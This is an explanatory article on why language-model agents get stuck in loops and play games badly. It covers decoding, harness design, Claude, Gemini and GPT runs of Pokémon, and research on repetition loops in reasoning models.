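# Why language models get stuck in loops and play games badly, and what this says about their capabilities

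## How does a language model play a game, and where can its feedback fail?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers connect these models to other software so that they can also run commands on a computer, search the web or press the buttons of a video game. A model that repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and receives the result is usually called an agent. Agents do professional programming work, but they also get stuck. They repeat an action that has just failed, spend hours acting on an early misreading, or lose games that a child can win. The best-known cases come from public runs in which Anthropic's Claude models played Pokémon.

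The conclusions we can draw from such a failure depend on where it arose, which may not be in the model. The software around the model determines what text it receives before each move, and much can go wrong there. It therefore helps to follow a single move from the screen to the button press and back.

### Tokens, probabilities and memory

A language model handles text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude models, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your"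 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A selection rule picks one word and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, so what it has already written is part of the input for what it writes next.

The simplest selection rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it tends to produce generic, repetitive text and that it is deterministic, so the same model with the same context always produces the same string. Determinism matters more for a game, because an agent that returns to exactly the same context will make exactly the same move.

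The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, usually adjusted by a setting called temperature. If u is a token's score and τ the temperature, the token's probability becomes exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. At a temperature of 10, the four words have almost equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Anthropic warns that even at temperature 0, identical inputs can give different outputs. Some models ignore the temperature a user sets. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as one of them, so a user who wants to add randomness to get that model out of a loop has to do it another way.

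Training sets a model's weights, the numbers from which it computes its scores, and playing doesn't change them, even over a hundred games. The model's play can still improve during a game because the text it receives includes the record of earlier moves. Researchers call this in-context learning. A developer may also train on the records of play afterwards, a use of agents' data described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), but the new weights apply only to later games. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model in terms of function calls, each of which starts from scratch, so any information the model is to use about the current run must be in the text of that call.

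That text has a maximum length, called the context window, which covers both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives its size as 1 million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for others. The document also says that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, an effect it calls context rot. So a line near the start of a very long game may still be in the window but have little influence on the next move.

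Most current models also write out reasoning before they answer. The user normally does not see this reasoning, but its tokens take up room in the context window like any others. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a response can include anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5, the user cannot switch the reasoning off, and according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the response omits its text by default.

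Whether the reasoning behind a move is kept for later moves depends on the model. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. Anthropic made a similar change between its older and newer models. If a harness sends each game state as a new message, an older model's context will show that the agent went left at the fork, but not why.

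### One cycle of play

The harness is the software that connects the model to the game and keeps track of the state. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a language model plus a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and a game works the same way. The harness sends the model its instructions and the current situation. The model reasons, then either gives a final answer or requests an action. The harness carries out the action, appends the result to the earlier text and calls the model again. One pass of thinking and acting is called a reasoning step. The length of a Pokémon run is usually measured in these steps, though a single step may include several button presses.

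*DiG-bench* (2026), a test of whether models can make discoveries in games, uses about the barest possible version. Its basic harness sends the task description and the opening state, and from then on it appends each new state to the conversation and accepts exactly one legal action in return, until the game ends. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gives this design a compact notation:

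C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

Here C(t) is the context at step t, a(t) is the action the model wrote, o(t) is what the environment returned, and ⊕ means "append". The model's next input contains both its action, word for word, and the result.

A context that keeps growing will eventually exceed the model's window, and harnesses handle this in different ways. The basic harness of *DiG-bench* drops the oldest steps. With GPT-5.5 it did so earlier than the model required, because the researchers used a hosted version with a window of 272,000 tokens, while the model itself allows 1 million. Codex uses compaction. Bolin explains that once the conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a much shorter list of items that represents it. *GameWorld* (2026), a set of standardized game tests, keeps a rolling record of the most recent rounds, each with its prompt, screenshot, reasoning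 and action, partly to keep the agent from repeating failed actions.

Other harnesses keep notes outside the conversation. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares two harnesses on the game Craftax. The "Basic" harness gives the model its last eight observations and actions at each turn. The "Guided Memory" harness gives it the last eight actions and rewards, along with a six-section scratchpad and a list of landmarks for each floor. Separate calls to the model update these notes every five steps and after events such as earning a reward, unlocking an achievement or changing floors. A door that fails to open is not among the listed events, so it would have to wait for the regular update. That update comes before the attempt drops out of the eight-step history, but it only helps if the model records the failure. The same model can therefore receive quite different text at the same door, depending on the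 harness.

### Three ways for feedback to fail

An invented example shows what can go wrong. An agent is playing a text adventure in which it types commands.

1. The agent is in a corridor with a door to the north and a kitchen to the east. It sends the command "open door". The game replies that the door is locked, and the harness appends the command and the reply to the context.
2. In its reasoning the model notes that the door is locked. Its next command is "open door".
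3. The same thing happens three more times. The context now holds "open door" five times in a row, and this pattern by itself makes a sixth more likely, whatever the replies in between.
4. After a long stretch of this the context is full, and the harness compacts it. The summary mentions the north door and the goal of reaching the room behind it. It does not mention the lock.
5. With only the summary to go on, the model sends "open door". The key has been in the kitchen all along.

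From the outside, this is one long action loop, in which an agent repeats an earlier action and gets the same result without making progress. But the causes differ from step to step, so they would need different repairs.

At the end of the example, the model makes its decision without the earlier result in its context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats this as a basic limit of agents without lasting memory, which cannot refer back to an event once it has left the window. Misperception has the same effect. If the game responds with a picture and the model mistakes a closed door for an open one, the model lacks the correct information even though it was on the screen. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, distinguishes "insufficient context", where the input lacks something essential, from "step loop", where the agent repeats earlier steps without justification.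 The words "without justification" matter because trying the door in step 5 is sensible for a player who has no information about the lock. To tell which failure occurred, one has to check what the context contained at that moment, because a list of the agent's commands is not enough.

In step 2, the reply is in the context and the model's reasoning mentions it, but the action stays the same. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of agents that use scientific tools, defines four measures of what an agent does after an error. "Adaptation" is the probability that the next action differs from the failed one. "Tuning" is the probability of success when the agent keeps the same tool and changes the input, and "switching" is the probability of success when it changes tools. "Loop escape" is one minus the probability that the agent repeats the action and fails again. Adaptation and loop escape differ only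 by the share of cases in which repeating the failed action works. That share can be large in a game with dice or moving characters, so repeating a failed action is not always a mistake. An agent can also change its action without making progress. If it tries "open door", then "push door", then "pull door", it scores perfectly on adaptation and loop escape even if the door stays shut. Only tuning and switching would show the failure, because they count successes.

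Step 3 involves the model's own earlier output. Each "open door" in the context makes another one more likely, separately from any effect of the game's reply. Gumaan measured this in six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights. Over a fixed set of four candidate actions, the probability of the failed command rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the harness had recorded the attempt and the error message. To find out whether the models were misreading the error, Gumaan replaced it with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure. Most of the rise remained, which suggests that the main cause was the presence of the command itself. These models are much smaller than the ones that play Pokémon, and the copying effect got weaker with size even within this small range, so the figures do not carry over to frontier systems. The experiment does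 establish that a test can distinguish "the model ignored the error" from "the model copied itself".

For the agent at the door, a rough version of the test would start by putting the sentence about the lock back into the context. If the agent then looks for a key, the problem was missing feedback. If it doesn't, the next step is to replace its five earlier commands with a neutral description of what it tried. If its behavior then changes, the old commands were probably causing the new ones. If it still tries the handle, the problem is in how the model chooses actions based on what it has read. Real runs mix these causes, as the example does, and compaction can replace one with another. The summary in step 4 removes the five repeated commands but also leaves out the lock.

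*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counts as a loop any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in one trial. By that measure, conditions with more loops had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.69). But the definition doesn't depend on what the actions achieve, so a player who walks the same corridor twice to fetch two different things would count as looping.

### Why games, and what bad play means

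Researchers use games to study these questions partly because the rules are explicit, so a program can check whether a move is legal and what it leads to, with no human judge. Progress is also easy to measure in badges, floors, points or wins, whereas much office work has no agreed score. Researchers can also keep the conditions steady. *GameWorld* uses one prompt template for all its games and changes only the rules, the role and controls, and the objective, so differences between models are less likely to come from differences in wording.

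Games also require many decisions that depend on one another. An item left behind in the first hour may be needed to open a door in the tenth. *Mastering PokeGym* (2026) describes the difficulty of its game environment by the number of possible states, possible actions and consecutive decisions. Even if a state includes only the player's position on the map and the camera's direction, in steps of one unit and one degree, the paper calculates about 67,000 states for the smallest map and about 870,000 for the largest. An agent can't try them all, and it has to work out where it is from pictures.

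"The model played badly" can mean several things, which call for different evidence. The most basic is that the model made an illegal move. This may have little to do with strategy, since a model can choose a good move but write it in a form that the game does not accept. *Diagnosing with Insights* accordingly classifies wrongly invoked tools as action failures, separate from reasoning failures. Some harnesses, like the basic one in *DiG-bench*, accept only legal actions, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores from tests where an illegal move loses the game.

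A legal move can still be worse than a known alternative. To show this, a researcher needs a standard, ideally optimal play, which means choosing the move with the best guaranteed or expected result. A computer can work this out completely for small games, and a strong program gives a very good approximation for chess. For a game like Pokémon, the best available standard is usually a comparison with human players or other models.

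Too little exploration is harder to trace to a single move, because each move can look reasonable given what the agent knows. The fault shows only in how little the agent has learned. An agent in an unfamiliar game has to use some moves to find out what is there, and one that settles for the first thing that works may never learn about the kitchen.

An agent can also make a plan without considering its consequences. For example, it finds the key, uses it on a cupboard because the cupboard is nearer, and the key breaks in the lock. Every command was legal and brought the agent closer to one of its goals. We can call this a mistake only after looking several moves ahead and asking whether the agent could have known that the key would break.

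## What happened when models played Pokémon?

Pokémon Red is a 1990s role-playing game for Nintendo's Game Boy. The player walks around a map of towns, caves and buildings, catches creatures and sends them into battle. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, then crosses a last cave, Victory Road, to face the game's strongest trainers, the Elite Four and the champion. Some routes stay closed until a creature has learned a certain move, such as CUT, which clears certain small trees, or STRENGTH, which moves boulders. Pokémon Blue is almost the same game, and FireRed is a later remake of Red.

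In February 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red on Twitch, under the name Claude Plays Pokémon. He wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. The model received a screenshot with an overlay that colored blocked tiles red and open ones cyan, along with some facts the harness read from the game's memory, such as the name of the current location. It could press buttons, pick a tile and have the harness walk there, and keep files of notes, which a second copy of Claude helped maintain.

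### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Mt. Moon

Mt. Moon is an early cave with a few levels and a few trainers to fight. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an early account by a viewer, reports that Claude took 78 hours to get out of it on the stream's second run. The same account gives 26 hours as an average player's time for the entire game. *Research Notes*, an anonymous hobbyist's comparison of three models, gives 69 hours for the first crossing of Mt. Moon. Neither source explains the difference between the 78-hour and 69-hour figures.

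Claude had several problems at once in the cave. It inched along solid rock looking for exits, which suggests poor vision. It tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten. It kept choosing a short dead end over the longer route out. It also spent hours searching a blank wall for a nonexistent path around the cave.

The second run ended after 35,000 actions, with two badges. The player must talk to a character called Bill to continue the story, but Claude kept circling through the same buildings instead, sometimes complaining that the game might be broken. For the third run, the project added a fuller memory system, with short-term and long-term files that Claude could edit and archive. Claude then lost a battle in Mt. Moon, and the game returned it to its last healing station, outside the cave. Claude wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave and deleted its notes on the route.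 The files had worked as intended, so better storage would not have helped. Later in the run, Claude went through the same cycle more than 100 times, entering Mt. Moon, getting stuck and using the move DIG to return to the entrance.

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* judged this play worse than a six-year-old's. One reader objected that people get stuck in the same game for equally silly reasons. At eight or nine, this reader could not get out of the first room, because the player has to stand on a mat and press down to leave. (Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier model, never got out of that room either.) The publisher made the mat easier to see in the remake. Others replied that a child who fails the same way five times starts to try something else. Both points seem right to me for the stream's early months, and together they make the time a model spends at an obstacle more informative than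 the fact that it got stuck there.

### Opus 4.5: the tree, the key and the mansion

The next four models on the stream, Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, got no further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although they reached the same point faster. Opus 4.5, which took over in late 2025, got further. It recognized doors and important buildings as soon as they came into view, made better use of its notes, and passed Mt. Moon with little trouble.

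Opus 4.5 then reached the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, where the player has to cut down a tree to get in. It spent about four days, or 8,000 reasoning steps, walking around the top of the building. It knew that CUT had something to do with getting in, so it tried to cut through the roof. The tree was in plain view on the screen, but the model walked past it while looking for an open path, and could notice it minutes later, once it had given up on finding one. It left to do another part of the game, and when it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately. Poor vision alone doesn't explain this, because the model could see the tree when it wasn't looking for something else.

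Claude had similar trouble in the Team Rocket Hideout, which it played in between. It wanted to reach an elevator to its right, but the only way forward began with two arrow tiles on its left. It visited the spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those visits. The search took about 9,000 steps, and at times Claude mistook a gray wall for the elevator.

In Silph Co., an eleven-floor office building, the player needs a key card that lies on the ground. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and often failed to see them, even though the harness put a small label on them. When it did see the card, it tended to mistake it for an unimportant character. It searched the floors repeatedly for weeks, until on one trip it picked up the card for no apparent reason. The search took just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the entire run before it.

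Viewers had expected the Safari Zone to be a major barrier, but it took Claude only 8,000 steps because it searched methodically and kept good notes. However, Claude planned poorly and left behind an item that it would later have to trade for STRENGTH, even though it had mentioned the item earlier. It easily fixed this mistake by following its notes straight back when it needed the item.

In the mansion on Cinnabar Island, however, Claude's notes hindered it. Switches there open some barriers and close others, and Claude could not work out which switch did what. It wrote down wrong conclusions and then acted on them. It took 112,000 steps to find the key hidden there, and observers thought it eventually succeeded by chance. By early February 2026 the run had reached 230,000 steps, and Claude was stuck again, in Victory Road.

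### Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in Victory Road

Victory Road is a cave with puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.5 gave no sign of recognizing the switches. Opus 4.6 started the game over and reached the cave in about 30,000 steps, a small fraction of what Opus 4.5 had needed, but then stayed there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles have too many tiles for that, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch.

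A viewer who followed the run closely says Opus 4.6 did notice that one tile looked different, and sometimes even wrote that it might be a switch, but usually dismissed it as an item or decoration. This contradicts the usual explanation, that the model could not see the switches. The viewer also says Claude once had a note describing what a switch looked like, which helped it with the next puzzles, but deleted it while tidying its files. If the viewer is right, the months in Victory Road had at least three causes: weak visual memory, a failure to look for the target before moving the boulder, and the deleted note. DIG made things worse because Claude could use it to leave the cave when it was stuck, which reset the puzzles.

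Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It recognized the switches without help, although Hershey had just added a tool for zooming in on parts of the screen. It was less likely than earlier versions to see things that weren't there when it was close to a goal, and quicker to abandon an approach that wasn't working. It could also steer around trainers, which earlier versions had treated as random encounters. After losing to the champion, it bought healing items before trying again.

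The people who chronicled the run still describe the gain over Opus 4.6 as incremental. Opus 4.7 made familiar kinds of mistakes. It mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, and in one boulder puzzle it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing left, even though its notes already gave the switch's position. Its readiness to try something else also slowed it down, because it left caves it could have solved and walked back to them later. But Opus 4.6 had already mastered most of the route. Every player must pass the same obstacles in this game, so a model that has been stuck at the last one for months may need only a modest improvement there to win.

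Luck and the harness also contributed. Claude happened to throw away the item that teaches DIG, so it could not use that move to reset the puzzles in Victory Road. The new harness could store screenshots and accepted longer sequences of button presses in a single step. Earlier changes, however, had removed both the second Claude that reviewed the player's work and some hints for interpreting the screen. Nobody has run the older models through the whole game on the new harness, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model.

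### The Gemini and GPT runs

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Pokémon Blue a year earlier, on May 2, 2025. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, ran the stream. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes it in detail. The first run took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run, with a newer version of the model and a harness he left unchanged, took 406.5 hours.

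Zhang's harness gave Gemini much of the information that Claude had to get from images. It translated the game's memory into text and built a map of every tile the player had seen, with a count of visits to each. Two more copies of Gemini had their own instructions, one for planning routes and the other for solving boulder puzzles. Zhang added the boulder solver after Gemini had got through two of Victory Road's four puzzles and then slowed down. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, Gemini played about as well as before, so its win is weak evidence that it could have recognized the switches that stopped Opus 4.6. The model still mattered, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find simpler routes on the same harness.

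Gemini could also get out of situations that no guide covers. On a sloping road that pushes the player south, a delay in the harness's button presses trapped it on one tile. After four hours of failed attempts, it used FLY, a move that carries the player to another town. Later Gemini models finished the game with less and less help. In about March 2026, one finished it with a harness comparable to Claude's, though that model could write programs to plan its routes.

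OpenAI's models finished in far fewer steps. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5.1 later finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer sequel, with a fairly simple harness.

| Model | Game finished | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | 106,505 | 813 hours |
| o3 | Red | 18,184 | more than 15 days |
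| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 | about 7 days |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 | 108 hours |

Steps and hours aren't directly comparable across the table's entries, so the table does not show that GPT-5 played sixteen times as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A step can be a single button press on one harness and a long walk on another. Even on Claude's stream, Opus 4.7 could enter longer button sequences, which lowered its step count, and one observer suspects that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to cover the same ground. Hours depend on how fast the model runs. Most such entries also rest on one run, so they don't show how much a second attempt would differ.

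*Research Notes* offers a fairer comparison because it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and o3 on nearly the same harness, though only for the early game. All three often misread the screen, and would walk confidently toward a bed or a plant in the starting room, mistaking it for the stairs. o3 produced some of the best play, but it also held on longest to its own errors. It once recorded the wrong position for some objects in a laboratory and searched the wrong spot for hundreds of actions, even though the objects were visible elsewhere on the screen. Claude was more likely to declare its earlier statements nonsense and start again. *Research Notes* expressed doubt that o3 would ever escape such a loop, but o3 finished the game on a different harness, which suggests that the right support could contain this flaw.

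### Panic and context poisoning

When Gemini's team was close to fainting or running out of attacks, its reasoning repeatedly stated that it had to heal at once or leave the dungeon. Its play also got worse, and it sometimes stopped using its route planner completely, even though it needed a way out. *Gemini 2.5* calls this pattern in the model's text and play "agent panic", without making any claim about feelings. The report gives no counts, but the pattern occurred often enough for viewers in the Twitch chat to point it out. The repeated alarm may have caused the bad play or only coincided with it, since a team is also likely to be weak late in a long dungeon, where the game is harder anyway.

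The report also uses the term "context poisoning" for cases in which false information about the game gets into several parts of the agent's context. In Zhang's harness, Gemini kept a list of goals, and every 100 turns a summary replaced the record of its actions. Every 1,000 turns, the harness condensed the summaries again. A false statement could outlast the observations that might have corrected it, and removing it from the summary did not remove it from the goals. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini looked for mistakes, but it read the same context and sometimes reinforced them.

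The best example is a thirsty guard who blocks a road. In Red and Blue, the player gets past by buying a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, the player must bring him an item called TEA, which the original games don't contain. Gemini was playing Blue, but it applied information from the remakes and spent many hours looking for the tea or trying to hand it over. Poisoned contexts also led Gemini to let its whole team faint, which costs half the player's money, to get back to a healing station.

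For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it had never seen the game. Several errors of this kind did not come back, but according to the report, the instruction may also have suppressed some useful knowledge.

A note can do the same damage on a much simpler harness. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the hobbyist Hu describes a small model that wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It followed this note over what the screen showed for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu gave up on the run. Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as past guesses and test them again.

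The larger models' notes have become more useful. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* shows a file in which Opus 4.6 recorded lessons from its own failures, for example that different entrances to a maze lead to different places and that a certain wall is solid along its whole length. A correct entry like the one about the wall saves thousands of steps. If it were wrong, the agent would rule out the exit for as long as it trusted the file, much as happened in the mansion on Cinnabar Island.

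### FireRed and the memorized walkthrough

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed from raw screenshots, with no map, navigation tool or information from the game's memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) listed FireRed among the games that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten. By the time of Fable 5's run, vision limited models less than it had a little over a year earlier, when they mistook beds for stairs.

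Anthropic did not publish the number of steps, the number of attempts or the cost. Hu therefore built a harness that gave Fable 5 only a screenshot, its own notes and the buttons, and ran it on a Chinese translation of FireRed. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, so it supports the first part of Anthropic's result but does not test the rest.

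The logs also showed that much of the fluency came from prior knowledge of Pokémon Red and FireRed, which are among the most thoroughly documented games on the internet. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote a plan that included collecting "Oak's Parcel", an item that the game did not mention until turn 219. Hu had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Such knowledge had helped in earlier runs as well. Gemini's first run overtook Claude partly because Gemini remembered that the way out of one city leads past a tree that the player can cut.

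To test how much the model's memory of the game had helped, Hu gave the same model and harness a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026, for which the model had probably seen few if any guides. *The Brave Wanderer* reports that in 2,000 turns, Fable 5 covered what a person would play in 40 to 60 minutes. In the same number of turns of FireRed, it had covered two and a half to three hours' worth. The model wrote the word "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed, and noted a repeated conversation 34 times, compared with 6. At turn 456, it stood in front of a healing station. A character sent it there more than a thousand turns later, and it was still guessing where the building was when the run ended.

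Hu points out that the fan-made game also has a harder opening maze, so the threefold gap does not measure memorization alone. Each game also got only a single run. A third game fits the pattern. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, August 2026) found that Fable 5 progressed faster on Sapphire, which has been in guides for two decades, than it had on FireRed. But knowing the route does not explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also knew the outline of Red and still spent three days in Mt. Moon.

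According to Notebookcheck, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, completed Portal in September 2026, using about 3,300 tool calls at a cost of less than $600. Portal is a puzzle game in which the player moves through three-dimensional rooms. The harness froze the game whenever the model was thinking, so the run did not test its reaction speed. Walkthroughs of Portal have been available since 2007, so it is unclear how many of the solutions Astra had to find for itself.

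## Why do models repeat the same text or the same failed action?

The Pokémon runs contain many kinds of repetition, mixed up with poor vision and bad notes. Researchers who want to know why models repeat themselves mostly use simpler settings. Some study repetition loops, in which a model produces the same text over and over within a single answer, without a game or tools. Others study action loops, in which an agent repeats a failed action even though it receives a result after each attempt. An explanation of action loops also has to cover why these results don't stop the agent.

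### Loops within a single answer

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew attention to the repetitive text that language models produce under greedy decoding and similar rules, and called it neural text degeneration. Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that each copy of a sentence in the context raises the probability of another copy.

Part of the explanation is a copying mechanism inside the models. Olsson and colleagues described it in 2022 and called its components induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of what the model has just written and raise the probability of whatever came next there. If an article has mentioned "Professor Okafor" once, induction heads make "Okafor" more likely after the next "Professor". This is useful in ordinary writing, but it also makes repetition more likely to continue. When a model starts a sentence that already appears five times in the text,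 each word has five earlier copies that favor the same next word.

Larger models and better training data made the problem less severe, but it came back with reasoning models and their long chains of thought. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured looping in nine open models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. The researchers drew 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. They counted an answer as a loop if it contained the same 30-gram, a stretch of 30 consecutive units of text, at least 20 times. They chose this strict test because, when they lowered both numbers to 10, nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a calculation that kept using the same algebraic expression.

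All nine models looped at temperature 0, and they looped less as the temperature rose. The table gives the share of looping answers at temperature 0 for seven of them.

| Model | Weights | Looping answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
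| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 4% |

Within each family, the smaller models loop more. The researchers also ranked the problems by difficulty, based on how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then looked for loops at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of its answers to the easy ones. Two Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped in 43% and 45% of their answers overall, looped more on the easy problems. They often found the solution and then got stuck announcing it, with lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they reached that point more often when the problem was easy.

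The best clue to the cause comes from comparing the OpenThinker3 models with QwQ. Developers trained the OpenThinker3 models on answers from QwQ, a larger model, using a method called distillation. If they had learned to imitate QwQ perfectly, they would loop as rarely as it does, in 4% of answers. The smallest OpenThinker3 model loops in 30%, so most of its loops must come from errors in what it learned.

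One of the student's answers shows such an error. The problem is to pair up twelve letters into two-letter words, put the words in alphabetical order, and find the probability that the last one contains the letter G. The student counted the possible pairings correctly, but then began restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order, and never stopped. The researchers cut the answer off just before the final loop and let both models continue from there. The teacher avoided the loop in all five attempts, while the student fell back into it every time. The researchers also sampled 50 more continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for any of the insights needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations, but in only one of the student's.

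### Why an easy step can beat the right one

Pipis and colleagues explain this kind of loop with a small mathematical result. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In each situation, the training data contains the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step with probability p. The easy step, such as restating a known fact, is the same in all n situations. Suppose also that the model can't tell the situations apart. It must then use the same probabilities in all of them, with q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the n correct steps.

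Training adjusts these probabilities to make the data as likely as possible, which means minimizing the average loss

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

while the probabilities add up to one. The minimum lies at q₀ = p, with (1 − p)/n for each of the others. The model learns exactly how often the easy step occurs, but has to divide the rest among all the steps that might be correct.

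With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step appears 70% of the time in the training data and the easy step 30% of the time. Greedy decoding with those probabilities would always make progress. But the model splits the 0.7 evenly among five candidates, so the correct step gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step, which still has 0.30. If the easy step is circular, meaning that it returns the model to the same situation, the model will keep picking it forever. Three candidates are enough to cause this, because each would get 0.23. With two, each would get 0.35, and greedy decoding would try one of them instead of the easy step.

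The calculation also shows why a higher temperature helps. At temperature 1, the model takes the correct step 14% of the time instead of never, so it eventually escapes the loop. But its probabilities are just as wrong as before, so its answer is still too long. If every other choice led back to the same point, the model would need about seven tries on average (1/0.14), compared with 1.4 for a model that had learned the right value of 0.7. Pipis and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped, but they still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

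To test the mechanism, the researchers trained a small model with about 85 million weights to find its way through a map. The start leads to a hub with five outgoing paths, one of which leads to the goal. At each point, the walks in the training data moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard decision is which path to take at the hub. With greedy decoding, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random.

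In another version, the training walks sometimes tried a wrong path first. At temperature 1, the model reached the goal about 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Shortening the paths made the choice at the hub easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared. This fits the finding that models loop less on easy AIME problems.

### Making the same mistake again

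In other loops, the model moves forward but keeps making the same mistake. In another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made an error, reached a contradiction, noticed it and started again, then made the same error. It repeated this sequence several times.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this on the map as well. This time the training walks chose among the five paths at random, with equal probability, and returned to the start after a wrong one, so there was nothing hard to learn. The model's probabilities were still slightly off, for example 0.25 for one path and 0.15 for another instead of 0.2 for each. These small errors mattered because they persisted from one visit to the next. The most probable choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub, so under greedy decoding,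 the model kept taking the same path and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

These errors persist partly because of what the model learned, regardless of what it has just written. Copying could also make the model repeat a choice, since its earlier choice is in its context. The researchers therefore looked at the second most probable choice, which greedy decoding never selects, so the model has no record of taking it. That choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits.

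Raising the temperature almost eliminated the problem here. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the model's walks were as long as the teacher's, because the model's probabilities were already nearly right. The model also stopped returning to failed paths, even with greedy decoding, when it was trained on walks that were slightly less likely to revisit a path already tried.

Once a loop has started for either reason, it becomes harder to leave. In the two AIME answers described above, the probability of the model's top choice rose toward 1 as the repetition went on. Pipis and colleagues produced this effect on the map by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop. These examples were too rare to change how the model began its walks, but from them it learned to keep looping once a walk had looped for a while. Pretraining text might have a similar effect, since some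 documents repeat the same passage many times.

The map is far simpler than a chain of thought, and the researchers could not identify every possible step in a real answer or how probable each one was. The AIME answers look like what the theory predicts, but several causes probably act at once. In the divisibility problem, for example, the student later got into another loop. When the researchers gave the teacher that text, it got stuck too, although it had easily corrected the student's error at an earlier point. Several rounds of confused text in the context may have been enough to make the better model loop.

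### Circular reasoning

In the letter problem, the model restated the same idea in different words before it began to repeat itself exactly. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found this to be typical. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops. Some require long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and others require many steps that depend on earlier ones, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The instructions tell the model to write out every step. The long calculations tended to produce loops of digits in all kinds of models. Loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models.

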